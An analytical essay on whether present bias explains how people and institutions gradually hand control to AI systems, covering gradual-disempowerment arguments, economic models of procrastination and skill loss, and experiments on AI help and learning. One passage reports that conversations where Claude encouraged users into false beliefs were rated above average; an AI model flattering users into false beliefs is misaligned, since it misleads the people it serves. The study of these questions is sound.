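# Present bias and the incremental handover of control to AI systems

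## Present bias and the gradual loss of human control

Present bias is the extra weight people give to the present over all later times. A person with present bias makes a plan, then drops it when the time comes to act. Economists have used the idea to explain credit card borrowing, low retirement saving and putting off unpleasant work. It may also help explain how people, firms and legislatures hand tasks and decisions to AI systems, since they often do so in small steps that each bring a benefit now and a loss of control later. Many such steps could add up to what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any revolt by AI systems.

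One everyday handover is the awkward personal message. Someone who has to end a relationship, or answer an angry relative, asks a chatbot what to write, copies the answer and sends it. The effort is gone at once. What the sender gives up comes later and is harder to see: some say in how the relationship goes, and some practice at finding the words. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for handovers like this in 1.5 million conversations that people held with Claude, the AI assistant of the company Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy they had Claude models sort the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached and then regretted it, often immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". (The remarks are illustrative, because the summaries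 leave out verbatim quotations.)

Signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way were rare, appearing in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,500. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is higher, because few people go back to a chatbot to report their regret. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they relied on Claude for value-laden decisions, but much less often than average when there were signs that they regretted those decisions. This looks like an immediate benefit followed by later regret, but it is weak evidence of present bias, because the ratings come from different conversations and someone who simply misjudged how a message would be received would also regret sending it.

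### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental handovers to AI could lead to a loss of human control across a whole society. Two of the researchers also worked on the study of Claude conversations. They hold that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. For example, a state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to give them representation, but it would have little reason to if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including labour, decision-making, art and even companionship. Decision-makers would then come under pressure to remove people from the process, and those who resisted would eventually be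 replaced by those who did not.

In this account, nobody has to intend the outcome, and no AI system has to seek power. People also can't easily use one part of society to protect another. A government might try to defend its citizens' economic position, but companies that gain from replacing workers would use some of the gain to influence the government and public opinion, and so gain more. Much of the argument depends on whether institutions were attentive to people only because they needed them. If laws, elections and loyalties keep working after that need has gone, the decline could slow or stop. By October 2026 the argument had reached the general news, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) quoted one researcher describing the problem as "civilization-scale".

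Some handovers matter far more than others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation could fail, places the existential danger in permanently losing the means to change course, not in AI doing work that people used to do. Someone who sends a message drafted by AI can still write the next one alone, but a ministry that has dismissed everyone who knew how to judge a benefit claim will find it much harder to return to human judgement.

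Kulveit and colleagues stress competition and incentives, which would push even a perfectly patient firm with perfect self-control to replace its staff. Present bias is therefore useful as an additional explanation only if it accounts for steps that competition does not. The nearest earlier claim is in Sahoo (2026), *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, which blames a different kind of short-sightedness. In Sahoo's account, governments respond rationally to whatever draws attention, so they attend to visible crises and neglect invisible structural risks. Nobody makes a plan and then breaks it. Sahoo supports the claim with a simulation in which human capacity to govern decays past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards. Those figures follow from the model's assumptions and are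 weak evidence about any actual government.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that any society would give up control so smoothly. On Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. In their account the public mostly looks on, but people have resisted new technology before: English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters fought in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Reactance, the psychological tendency to try to regain a freedom that someone seems to be taking away, is another reason to expect resistance.

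Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths, whereas gradual scenarios assume a single worldwide decline. He bases this conclusion on the contrast between the European Union's stricter AI laws, the Chinese Communist Party's control over deployment, and the lighter approach of the United States. The mere expectation of advanced AI could change how it develops, if enough people act on that expectation before the technology arrives. Jedlička's title refers to this as the "social singularity".

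Much of this is fair, but it weakens the gradual argument less than it first seems to. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that the pressures in each part of society spill over into the others. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that events could follow the gradual path for an extended period before unrest breaks out, and that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. If the danger is losing the means to change course, a revolt after that loss would be too late. Differences between countries help only as long as competition doesn't force the cautious ones to keep up with those pressing ahead.

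Reactance also requires a perceived threat. Someone who asks for help with a message and likes the answer enough to click thumbs-up probably perceives none. People unite more easily against job losses than against a convenience that each of them chose freely. Present bias, if it matters at all, is likely to matter in the handovers that nobody protests against.

### How present bias works

Economists write present bias as a set of weights on the present and the future. In the version that Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, describe as the most common in behavioural economics, a person values a stream of pleasures and pains as

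$$U_t = u_t + \beta\delta\,u_{t+1} + \beta\delta^2 u_{t+2} + \beta\delta^3 u_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where u with a subscript is what the person feels in that period. The weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The ordinary discount factor, δ, takes something off with every further period of waiting. The other factor, β, applies once, to everything that is not now. If β equals 1 it makes no difference, and if β is below 1 the person has present bias.

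Suppose that handing a task to an AI system saves effort worth 10 on the day of the handover but gives up control worth 0.1 a week over the next 120 weeks, or 12 in total. Let δ be 1, so that delay alone does not reduce value. If a person decides a month in advance, the saved effort and the lost control both lie in the future, so β shrinks them in the same proportion. The loss still outweighs the gain by 12 to 10, and the person refuses. If the same person decides on the day itself, with a β of 0.7, the saved effort counts in full while the lost control counts for only 0.7 × 12, or 8.4. The person now accepts, despite having learned nothing new.

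With these illustrative costs, present bias reverses the decision only if the saved effort is worth between 8.4 and 12. Above 12, the person would also accept in advance, and below 8.4, the person would refuse even on the day. Present bias therefore changes the decision only when the costs and benefits are close. It isn't needed to explain a handover with overwhelming advantages, but repeated close decisions could still add up to a large handover of control.

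Plain impatience can look like present bias to an observer. A person with no present bias (β equal to 1) but a δ of 0.99 a week would value the 120 weeks of lost control at about 6.9, and would accept the handover for a benefit of 10. Even much milder discounting, of about 15 per cent a year, brings the cost just below 10. But the impatient person would make the same choice a month ahead, because moving the whole choice into the future multiplies the benefit and the cost by the same power of δ. An observer who sees someone accept a handover therefore learns nothing about β without also knowing what that person would have chosen earlier.

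People also differ in whether they foresee their own present bias. A naive person, who does not foresee it, refuses the handover when asked a month ahead, expects to refuse it on the day, and is then surprised to accept it. A sophisticated person knows that 10 will beat 8.4 when the time comes. From a month away the handover looks like a net loss of 2, which β shrinks to 1.4, so the sophisticated person would accept up to 1.4 worth of trouble today to remove the option, for example by deleting the app or promising a friend to write the message unaided. Arrangements that restrict or penalise a person's own later choices are called commitment devices. Naive people see no use for them because they already expect to refuse.

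Laibson and Maxted (2023), in *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, review experiments that place the sharp drop in a reward's value, with a β below 0.9, somewhere between minutes and days from the present. A chatbot's help arrives well within that time. A firm's savings on wages don't obviously count as immediate, because they build up over months and come as money, whereas Ericson and Laibson point out that the theory of present bias concerns pleasures and pains as people experience them. The theory applies better to a manager who spares himself a tedious round of hiring than to the firm's savings.

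Present bias is even harder to apply to governments, and Laibson and Maxted warn that the short time scale may not apply to them. The formula can describe more than individuals, since the economists Phelps and Pollak first used it in 1968 for generations, with each later period standing for the people then alive. But a low β then means that one generation cares less about its successors, which is a different failing from poor self-control. An explanation of a legislature's conduct by present bias therefore has to show whose present is being favored.

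### Signs of present bias and rival explanations

Three kinds of evidence would point to present bias in a handover to AI, though each can mislead: choices that people reverse as the time to act nears, plans they do not keep or forecasts they do not meet, and a willingness to restrict their own later choices.

A reversal is the most direct evidence of present bias, provided that nothing else has changed. A runner who skips training because of a twisted ankle, for example, does not count. Ericson and Laibson list other reasons people may choose more impatiently for today than for tomorrow, including temptation, errors in forecasting the future, and reasonable doubt that somebody else will deliver a promised later reward. They prefer the broader term "present-focused preferences", partly because calling the behaviour a bias presumes that it is a mistake.

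It is easier to find examples of people not keeping their plans. Sharma and colleagues describe some of the heaviest users in the Claude conversations who kept coming back for guidance even though they had said they intended to act independently. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave people simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, and let them choose whether to use a chatbot. A separate group only said how they would prefer to do each task. That group chose AI for 33 per cent of tasks, while the people who did the tasks used it for 47 per cent. For the easier versions, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent.

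These are averages from two groups, so we can't tell whether any one person departed from their own forecast. Yu and colleagues also found that people overestimated how much AI would help, which could be another explanation for the gap. They expected AI to save 55.7 seconds a task, but it saved 7.5, and on the easier tasks it made them 10 seconds slower. Someone who expects to save that much time could choose AI without any present bias. But overestimation can't easily explain the whole gap, because the group that only stated a preference presumably made the same mistake and still chose to work alone more often. Having the task in front of them seems to have made people more likely to choose AI. It is hard to say whether present bias (β) was the reason, since using AI for a sum like 27 plus 56 has no obvious later drawback to weigh against the effort saved.

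Willingness to restrict oneself is the hardest sign of present bias to interpret. Ericson and Laibson note that markets offer few pure commitment devices and that people will usually pay little for them, even in laboratory experiments designed to measure demand. People who are naive about their own present bias would see little need for such devices, so the lack of commitment is only weak evidence against present bias.

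Five other explanations compete with it, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Does the choice reverse as the moment nears? | Do plans or forecasts fail? | Would the decision-maker restrict their own later choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Yes | Yes, if naive | Yes, if sophisticated |
| Impatience | No | No | No |
| Justified trust in the AI system | Only if the system has improved meanwhile | Only if it does better than expected | No |
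| Ignorance of the cost | No, unless the cost comes to light | The handover goes to plan, but the cost is a surprise | No |
| Competition | Only if a rival moves | Yes, when a rival moves first | Yes, if rivals accept the same limit |
| Costs that fall on others | No | No | No, though the people who pay might want it |

If trust is justified, the handover is not a mistake. Sharma and colleagues, for example, see no loss of power when people lose the skill of navigating by the stars but gain satellite navigation. People can remain unaware of a loss for a long time, because they don't regret what they never notice. In the same ratings, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement scored above average. Several explanations can also be true at once. A manager may be under pressure from a rival, underestimate what the firm will lose, and expect to retire before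 the loss shows.

Competition is the alternative explanation most easily confused with present bias, because it too can make people ask for limits on themselves. Suppose two firms, each with a β of 1, face the same choice as before, a handover worth 10 that costs 12. Suppose also that a firm that hands over alone takes customers worth 5 from the other. If neither hands over, both get 0. If only one does, it gains 3 and the other loses 5. If both do, each loses 2. Whatever the other does, each firm does better by handing over, so both do, although they would gladly have signed a ban that bound them both. Neither has a self-control problem, and neither would want a ban that applied to itself alone.

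A sophisticated person with present bias would want exactly that, since the opponent is their own later self. But even a limit that someone takes on alone can be a move against rivals. Ericson and Laibson reserve the word "commitment" for cases like the smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet. They exclude the general who burns the bridge behind her army to show the enemy that her soldiers cannot retreat. Unlike the smoker's act, the general's works only if the enemy sees it. A company that publishes a promise of restraint could be binding its later self or trying to influence its rivals, and it helps to ask whether it would keep the same rule in private, with its rivals unrestricted.

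## How small handovers add up

A series of choices can end badly even when each choice is nearly right. *Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991) gives an example from when Akerlof, an economist, was living in India. A visiting friend left a box of clothes with him to send to the United States, which he expected to take a full day. Every morning for over eight months he decided to send the box the next morning, and he finally put it in with the belongings of another friend who was going home.

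In Akerlof's model, sending the box takes a day's work, valued at c, and each day that the friend has his clothes is worth x. The sender gives extra weight to work done today, because today's other activities seem pressing while next week's are still vague. As long as that extra weight is greater than x, sending the box tomorrow looks better than sending it today, and the same is true the next morning. Eventually so few days remain that sending the clothes is no longer worth a day's work. The extra weight on today's work has the same effect as a β below 1.

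*Akerlof on Procrastination* (2025), a blog post that reprints much of the lecture, objects that waiting was sensible because parcels from India were slow and might never arrive, and a traveller with room in a suitcase would eventually turn up. That could explain why the box went unsent, but not why Akerlof planned each morning to send it the next day, since someone waiting for a traveller would have made no such plan.

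Akerlof also discusses obedience, using Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people gave what they believed were strong electric shocks to others. In Akerlof's account, people judge an action by how far it departs from their previous one, so a leader who keeps the steps small can get them to do things they would have refused at the start. Handovers to AI could work the same way. A manager who lets an AI system draft letters, then send them, then decide who gets one may compare each arrangement only with the one before it. This isn't present bias, because it doesn't depend on when the consequences arrive, but it could make the effects of present bias worse.

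### The cost of a single step

Present bias by itself can do only limited damage in a single handover. Call the immediate gain B and the later loss of control C. A person with present bias accepts the handover if B is greater than βC, but it is a mistake if B is less than C. The bias therefore causes a mistake only when

$$\beta C < B < C$$

and the loss, C − B, is always less than (1 − β)C. With a C of 12, as in the earlier example, and a β of 0.9, only gains between 10.8 and 12 tip the choice, and the person loses less than 1.2.

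Suppose someone considers 100 separate handovers that each cause a loss of 12, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 24. With a β of 0.9, this person rightly accepts about 50 of them and wrongly accepts about 5. The 5 mistakes cause a net loss of about 3 in total, while the 50 good handovers bring a net gain of about 300. With a β of 0.7, there are about 15 mistakes, which cause a net loss of about 27. The total loss from mistakes grows with the square of 1 − β, because a stronger bias makes mistakes both more frequent and larger. It would also be much greater if most of the choices were close. If all 100 gains were spread evenly between 10.8 and 12, a person with a β of 0.9 would accept every handover and have a net loss of about 60.

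These sums are correct only if C covers everything the person gives up. If each handover makes the next one harder to refuse, or all of them harder to reverse, the true loss is higher. A person who overlooks this can lose far more than (1 − β)C, but the extra loss comes from ignorance rather than present bias.

### How strong is present bias?

How much present bias people show depends on what they are choosing. In 2015, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found significant present bias when people allocated work over time, but none when they allocated money. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) pooled 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter β from 28 articles, all using a method in which people divide money or work between an earlier and a later date. On average people were present-biased, but the estimates varied widely,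 mainly according to whether people were allocating money. The paper also found signs that researchers were somewhat more likely to report results that showed present bias. Correcting for this reduced the difference between the estimates for money and those for other things.

A 2026 experiment by Cerrone and colleagues measured present bias for both effort and money in the same people. Over three days, just over 100 participants decided how many strings of characters to type for pay, sometimes for the same day and sometimes for a later one. They chose about 14 per cent fewer tasks when the work was due that day. The estimates of β for effort ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. For money they ranged from 0.95 to 1.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias.

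If β is 0.75, a handover that gives up later control worth 12 becomes tempting once it saves effort worth 9. If β is 0.95, the gain has to reach 11.4. Present bias could therefore explain a fair number of handovers by people who want to save effort, but very few by firms that want to save on wages.

Present bias may be even stronger with AI assistance than these estimates suggest. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter is almost certain to get a draft within seconds.

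### Putting off taking control back

Present bias can do much more damage after a handover, when a person wants to reverse it. The effort of relearning a task comes at once, while the benefits of doing it oneself again come later. Suppose that taking a task back costs 10, once, and that every week without it costs 0.1. To a person with a β of 0.9, doing it today costs 10, but doing it next week seems to cost only

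$$0.9 \times (10 + 0.1) = 9.09$$

A naive person, who does not foresee their own present bias, puts off taking a task back from an AI system and sincerely intends to do it next week. The next week they face the same trade-off and put it off again. After 100 weeks, the total loss from the delay equals the effort that taking the task back would have required, and the person still plans to start.

Even a tiny bias can make a naive person wait forever. With a β of 0.99, waiting a week seems to cost 9.999, which is less than the 10 it costs to act now. In a single handover costing 12, the same β could cause a loss of at most 0.12. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) proves more generally that when a task has to be done once and is unpleasant at the time, a naive person can suffer a severe loss through repeated delay, however small the bias. A small bias can do only a little harm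 to a sophisticated person.

In the example, a sophisticated person with a β of 0.9 knows that next week will be no easier. Waiting k weeks seems to cost 0.9 × (10 + 0.1k), which is 9.99 for 11 weeks and 10.08 for 12. The person therefore won't accept a delay of 12 weeks or more, and takes the task back within 11 weeks at an extra cost of at most 1.1.

Most people are probably partly aware of their present bias. The participants in Cerrone's experiment expected to choose about 10 per cent fewer tasks for the same day, but actually chose 14 per cent fewer. Their predictions implied that they believed their β for effort was between 0.80 and 0.88, which was too high. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) show in *Choice and Procrastination* that such partial awareness may not help at all. For example, a person with a β of 0.75 who believes it will be 0.84 from next week on is willing to wait up to 33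 weeks to do a task, but expects to wait no more than 19 when they next decide. Putting the task off therefore always seems to mean a delay of at most 20 weeks, which is acceptable, so the person never does it.

In practice, people rarely delay forever. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that deadlines can force people to act. They add that people may eventually learn that their plans are worthless, but suspect that such learning is slow and carries over poorly from one situation to another. A person who uses AI for everyday writing may never face a deadline for learning to write unaided again.

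Taking control back may also get harder over time, as skills fade and experienced colleagues leave. Suppose the effort required starts at 10 and rises by 0.2 a week, on top of the weekly loss of 0.1. The naive person still delays, because present bias makes next week's effort and the loss from waiting seem like 9.27 in total, which is less than 10. The temptation to wait grows, since present bias takes a tenth off an ever larger sum. After a year, taking the task back requires an effort of 20.4. The rising effort makes the sophisticated person less willing to wait. At the start, they would accept a delay of only 3 weeks instead of 11.

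O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper has a similar example. Someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that evening's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person with no present bias writes the report on the first Saturday. With a β of 0.5, a naive person goes to the first three films, each time expecting to write the report the following week, and then misses the best one. A sophisticated person with the same β foresees this and writes the report on the second Saturday.

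Delay can also lead a person to give up on taking back control. Suppose that control of the task is worth 0.1 a week for only 120 weeks, or 12 in total. Taking it back immediately for 10 would leave a gain of 2. Each week of delay reduces that gain by only 0.1, but after 20 weeks the remaining control is worth 10 and taking it back would bring no gain. A naive person who has waited this long is right to give up, just as Akerlof was eventually right not to post the box.

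Having more ways to take control back can make matters worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin's later paper shows that people choose which task to plan by its long-run benefit, but decide whether to start it today by weighing the immediate effort against the harm of a short delay. They can therefore pass over a modest plan for an ambitious one that they never carry out. A translator who could easily do one page a day without AI might decide instead to take a full refresher course, keep postponing it, and end up doing neither.

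Foresight is less helpful when the reward is immediate, as in the original handover. In another version of the film example, a person has a coupon for only one of the four films. A naive person with a β of 0.5 plans to wait for the best film but gives in at the third, while a sophisticated person goes to the first and worst. The sophisticated person knows they would give in at the third film, so they expect to settle for the second and may as well go now. Similarly, someone who would do better to wait for a more reliable AI system may see little reason to hold out today if they expect to give in before it arrives. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that a little uncertainty about one's future behaviour would weaken this effect.

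People may put things off because of present bias, but also because they expect to have more time next week than they will. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) tested this in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, a two-week study in which some participants were shown how much work they had postponed in the first week. Someone who had been too optimistic about their free time should respond by postponing less, while someone who had been unaware of their present bias should become more willing to commit to a plan. Of the participants who could be classified, 39 per cent fitted optimism alone, 25 per cent fitted present bias alone, 21 per cent showed both patterns, and 15 per cent showed neither. So people who keep postponing the day when they will do without AI may be doing so because they overestimate how much free time they will have later.

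### Losing skill without present bias

A person can also come to depend on AI without any present bias at all. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who faces a steady stream of similar tasks and hands a share of them, p, to an AI system. The person's skill is θ and the AI system's skill is θₐ, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill and delegation change according to two equations, in which a dot means the rate of change, E is the person's error and Eₐ is the AI system's error:

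$$\dot{\theta} = \theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\right]$$

$$\dot{p} = \kappa\,p(1-p)\left[E - E_a\right]$$

In the first equation, skill grows faster when the person still does a larger share of the tasks, 1 − p, and has more left to learn, 1 − θ. It fades with the share handed over, at a rate set by Δ. The second equation compares the person's error, E = (1 − θ)², with the AI system's error, Eₐ = (1 − θₐ)². The person hands over more when the AI system does better than they do and less when it does worse, at a speed set by κ. The terms in front of the brackets keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

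If the person always handed over the same share of tasks, skill would settle at a single level. With a Δ of 2, for example, someone who always delegates a third of the tasks ends up with a skill of 0.5. But when delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes: the person either reaches a skill of 1 and delegates nothing, or falls to 0 and delegates everything. Each outcome reinforces itself because people who delegate less get more practice and then need less help, and the reverse happens to people who delegate more.

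A person's initial skill and the share of tasks they delegate at first help determine whether they eventually lose the skill or master it. If the AI system's skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2, a person with a skill of 0.5 eventually loses it if they start by delegating slightly more than a third of the tasks, and masters it if they start slightly below a third. This threshold is lower for less skilled people, so beginners are the most at risk.

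Better AI lowers this boundary. A more capable system outperforms the person for longer, so the person keeps delegating more and practising less. If the AI system's skill is 0.8, even a person with a skill of 0.8 loses that skill if they start by delegating more than about 11 per cent of tasks. For the person with a skill of 0.5, the boundary falls from 33 per cent to 11 per cent or less.

The person in this model responds to current performance without considering how delegation will affect their skill. The equations do not discount the future, so someone with no present bias who did not know about this effect could behave in the same way. In the model, ignorance is therefore enough to cause a long-run loss, though present bias could still stop people who know about the effect from practising.

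Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI system performs better with its help at first, but eventually performs worse than they would have without it. The proof assumes that practice alone would bring anyone to perfect skill and that the AI system never reaches it. The loss of performance shrinks as AI improves. For a person who delegates everything, the error is 0.25 when the AI system's skill is 0.5, but 0.04 when it is 0.8. If AI became better than any human at a task, performance would not suffer, but the person would still lose the ability to do the task alone or to judge the result, which would make control harder to take back.

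The model is meant to show which outcomes are possible, and its numbers are not estimates for real people. Huang and Vishnoi find the same two outcomes in several variations of the model. In one where people learn something by studying the AI system's work, those who delegate everything keep some skill but still become dependent. Overestimating the AI system makes the low-skill outcome more likely, and Yu and colleagues found that people greatly overestimated how much time a chatbot would save them.

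### Do people undervalue control?

People may enjoy making decisions, so they may feel some of the loss of control immediately, and not only later as the examples so far have assumed. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Bartling, Fehr and Herz let people in a laboratory make a decision themselves or delegate it to another participant. On average, people valued keeping the decision at more than it was worth to them in earnings.

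An immediate pleasure of this kind protects against present bias, because β does not shrink it. Suppose a handover saves effort worth 11.5 now but gives up control worth 12 later. A person with a β of 0.9 values the later loss at only 10.8, so they wrongly accept. If the person also enjoys making the decision, and that enjoyment is worth 1 on the day, the immediate gain from the handover falls to 10.5 and they refuse.

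The same enjoyment helps much less with getting control back. It lowers the immediate burden from 10 to 9 when someone takes the task back, but waiting a week seems to carry a burden of only 0.9 × 9.1, or 8.19, so a naive person still waits. People could therefore value control enough to refuse many handovers and still fail to reverse the ones they had accepted.

It is also unclear how far the laboratory result applies to AI. The participants decided whether to give power to another person, whose interests differed from their own. A chatbot that offers to draft an email seems to have no competing interests, and people may not think of the draft as a decision. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people used a chatbot for simple sums, which suggests that they do not value doing every task themselves.

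A more direct test would ask people how much they would pay to keep a decision before an AI system takes it over, and how much effort they would make to get it back some weeks later. If present bias stops them from taking it back, many should agree to make the effort when it is a month away, then change their minds on the day.

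## Chess students who could ask an AI for the move

Chess students who train to improve are good subjects for a test of present bias, because they have a long-term goal and can give it up for some ease now. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed just over 200 of them for 12 weeks for their paper *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). Some of the students had a button that showed them the best move whenever they asked.

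Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and that about half were 18 or younger. They received $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes the platform they trained on, where they played against a chess engine set to their own level. At critical moments, the platform alerted them that there was an optimal move to find, without revealing it. After they had moved, it either confirmed that they had found the move or showed and explained the one they had missed. Everyone got these alerts. The researchers also gave a random part of the group a button that, at any point in a game, revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

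Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that after 12 weeks, students without a button to ask the AI for the move had improved by 64 per cent, and those with it by only 30 per cent. The students with the button played better at first during training, but the others caught up, and did much better once nobody had any help. Tests some weeks later still showed a gap, according to *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview with Hamsa Bastani.

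Students asked for about 5 moves a game in the first week and 11 in the last, or one every three to four moves. They also played 24 per cent fewer training games than the students without the button, so less practice may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. If improvement rose in proportion to the number of games, playing 24 per cent fewer would have reduced the improvement from 64 per cent to about 49, not 30.

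These results don't show that the students would have done better without the platform. Glessmer reports that both groups learned more than students who took no part in the study, although keener students may have been more likely to sign up.

### Which requests did the harm

The loss came from asking for the move in positions that were difficult for the student but that the student could solve. Asking in trivial positions, or in ones far beyond the student's ability, made little difference.

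The earlier model of present bias fits this pattern well. Suppose finding a move in a trivial position takes effort worth 1 and teaches nothing, while finding one in a hopelessly difficult position takes effort worth 20 and teaches something worth 1. Pressing the button is sensible in both. A position within reach might take effort worth 10 and build skill worth 12 later. A student with a β of 1 would work out the move alone, but to a student with a β of 0.75 the skill seems worth only 9, so they press the button there too. In this example, present bias changes the decision only where asking the AI does harm.

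More motivated students, measured by the hours a week they had spent on chess before the study, lost much less learning by having the button, though even the most motivated learned less with it than without it. Presumably they valued future skill more, which would make giving it up less tempting at any β. Skill did not protect students in the same way, and both beginners and advanced players relied on the button too much. The engine matched each student's level, so strong players also kept getting positions that were hard for them, which helps explain why they overused it too.

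The researchers' advice to designers is inconsistent. In INSEAD Knowledge, Poulidis recommends limiting help on problems that are hard but feasible and allowing it freely on others. Knowledge at Wharton recommends giving help only on hard but feasible problems. The results support Poulidis if "help" means the finished answer. They don't show whether to limit alerts that leave the student to find the move, because both groups had those alerts.

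### Was it present bias?

The students seem to have known that asking the AI for moves was bad for their learning. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one told the researchers. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation here than for most handovers to AI. But the evidence comes from surveys and interviews after the training, and some students may have realized this only as they trained. They may also have known that the button was bad for them without realizing that it was more than halving their progress.

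Broken plans or reversed choices would be stronger evidence of present bias, but there is no record that anyone asked the students beforehand how often they meant to use the button. Students could also have pressed it knowingly, out of plain impatience. That seems unlikely in people who had already trained for a year, but the experiment can't rule it out. The platform also ranked students on a leaderboard by engagement and performance. If revealed moves helped students climb it, some may have requested them in order to compete.

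Present bias alone does not easily explain the rise in requests. A student with a constant β who weighs the same effort against the same loss of skill should press the button as often in the first week as in the last, so something else must have changed. It may be how much effort the task seems to take. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that once people are used to AI finishing a task in seconds, doing it alone starts to feel like more work. In the example above, the skill seemed worth 9 to a student with a β of 0.75, so a position that took effort worth 8 in the first week would not have tempted them to ask for the move. If the same position felt like 10 by the last week, they would have been tempted.

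The platform gave students no way to disable the button in advance, so the decisive test, whether they would choose to do so, is missing. The closest evidence is a survey question about what type of training they would prefer in future. Among students who had trained with the button, 40 per cent chose training with no tips at all, the most popular answer. Glessmer reads this as a wish to avoid temptation, which is what someone aware of their own present bias would want. But the question was hypothetical, with nothing at stake, and the choice would also have removed the alerts, which gave no answers away. Many students said that pressing the button had made training feel less rewarding, so some may have chosen no tips just to enjoy training more.

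The students might have wanted the button removed even if they rarely pressed it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a researcher who can use AI to succeed at a short project now or work on a longer one with a larger payoff. If the quick payoff is tempting and self-control takes effort, having access to AI can make the researcher worse off even if they never use it, although in some cases it increases the skill they acquire. In the simpler model with β and δ, an option that a person is certain to refuse doesn't make them worse off.

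Before each week's games, a better experiment would let students switch the button off for that week or sign a contract limiting their use of it. If students are present-biased, some should accept one of these limits and then want the button back during a difficult game.

### When AI help does less harm

Liu and colleagues found a similar loss of performance after much briefer use. They paid 354 people in the United States to solve 15 fraction problems online. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems. It had been given the solutions in advance, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

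These figures exaggerate the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. After all exclusions, the AI group had lost 6 people and the other group 43, which probably removed many of the weakest people from the group without the assistant. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 people, whom they tested before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved was smaller, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the other group 77 per cent. The AI group skipped 10 per cent and the other group 7 per cent, a difference that could have been chance. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, with 201 people, the groups differed on both measures. The AI group solved 76 per cent and skipped 8 per cent, while the other group solved 89 per cent and skipped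 1 per cent.

Glessmer doubts that skipping measures persistence here, because participants earned the same few dollars however long they took and had no reason to care about fractions. Participants without AI earned the same fee, so the fee alone can't explain the differences between the groups, but annoyance at losing the assistant might. The objection matters even more for present bias, because someone with no use for the skill gives up nothing by taking the answer. These experiments therefore show how instant answers affect later effort, but not that anyone chose against their own long-term interest.

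An experiment with 211 undergraduates gave the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the computer rooms allowed ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students from the ChatGPT rooms scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56 per cent. Some of them broke the rules during this test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the lead was 3.9 points, though the evidence for this gain is weaker.

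Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. The few who only had it do the work handed in much better essays, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had never had AI. This comparison is only suggestive, because the group probably had fewer than ten students and they chose to use ChatGPT that way. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found a similar pattern among students learning to code. Access to AI had no overall effect, but students who let it solve their exercises covered more topics and understood each one less well, while those who asked for explanations understood more.

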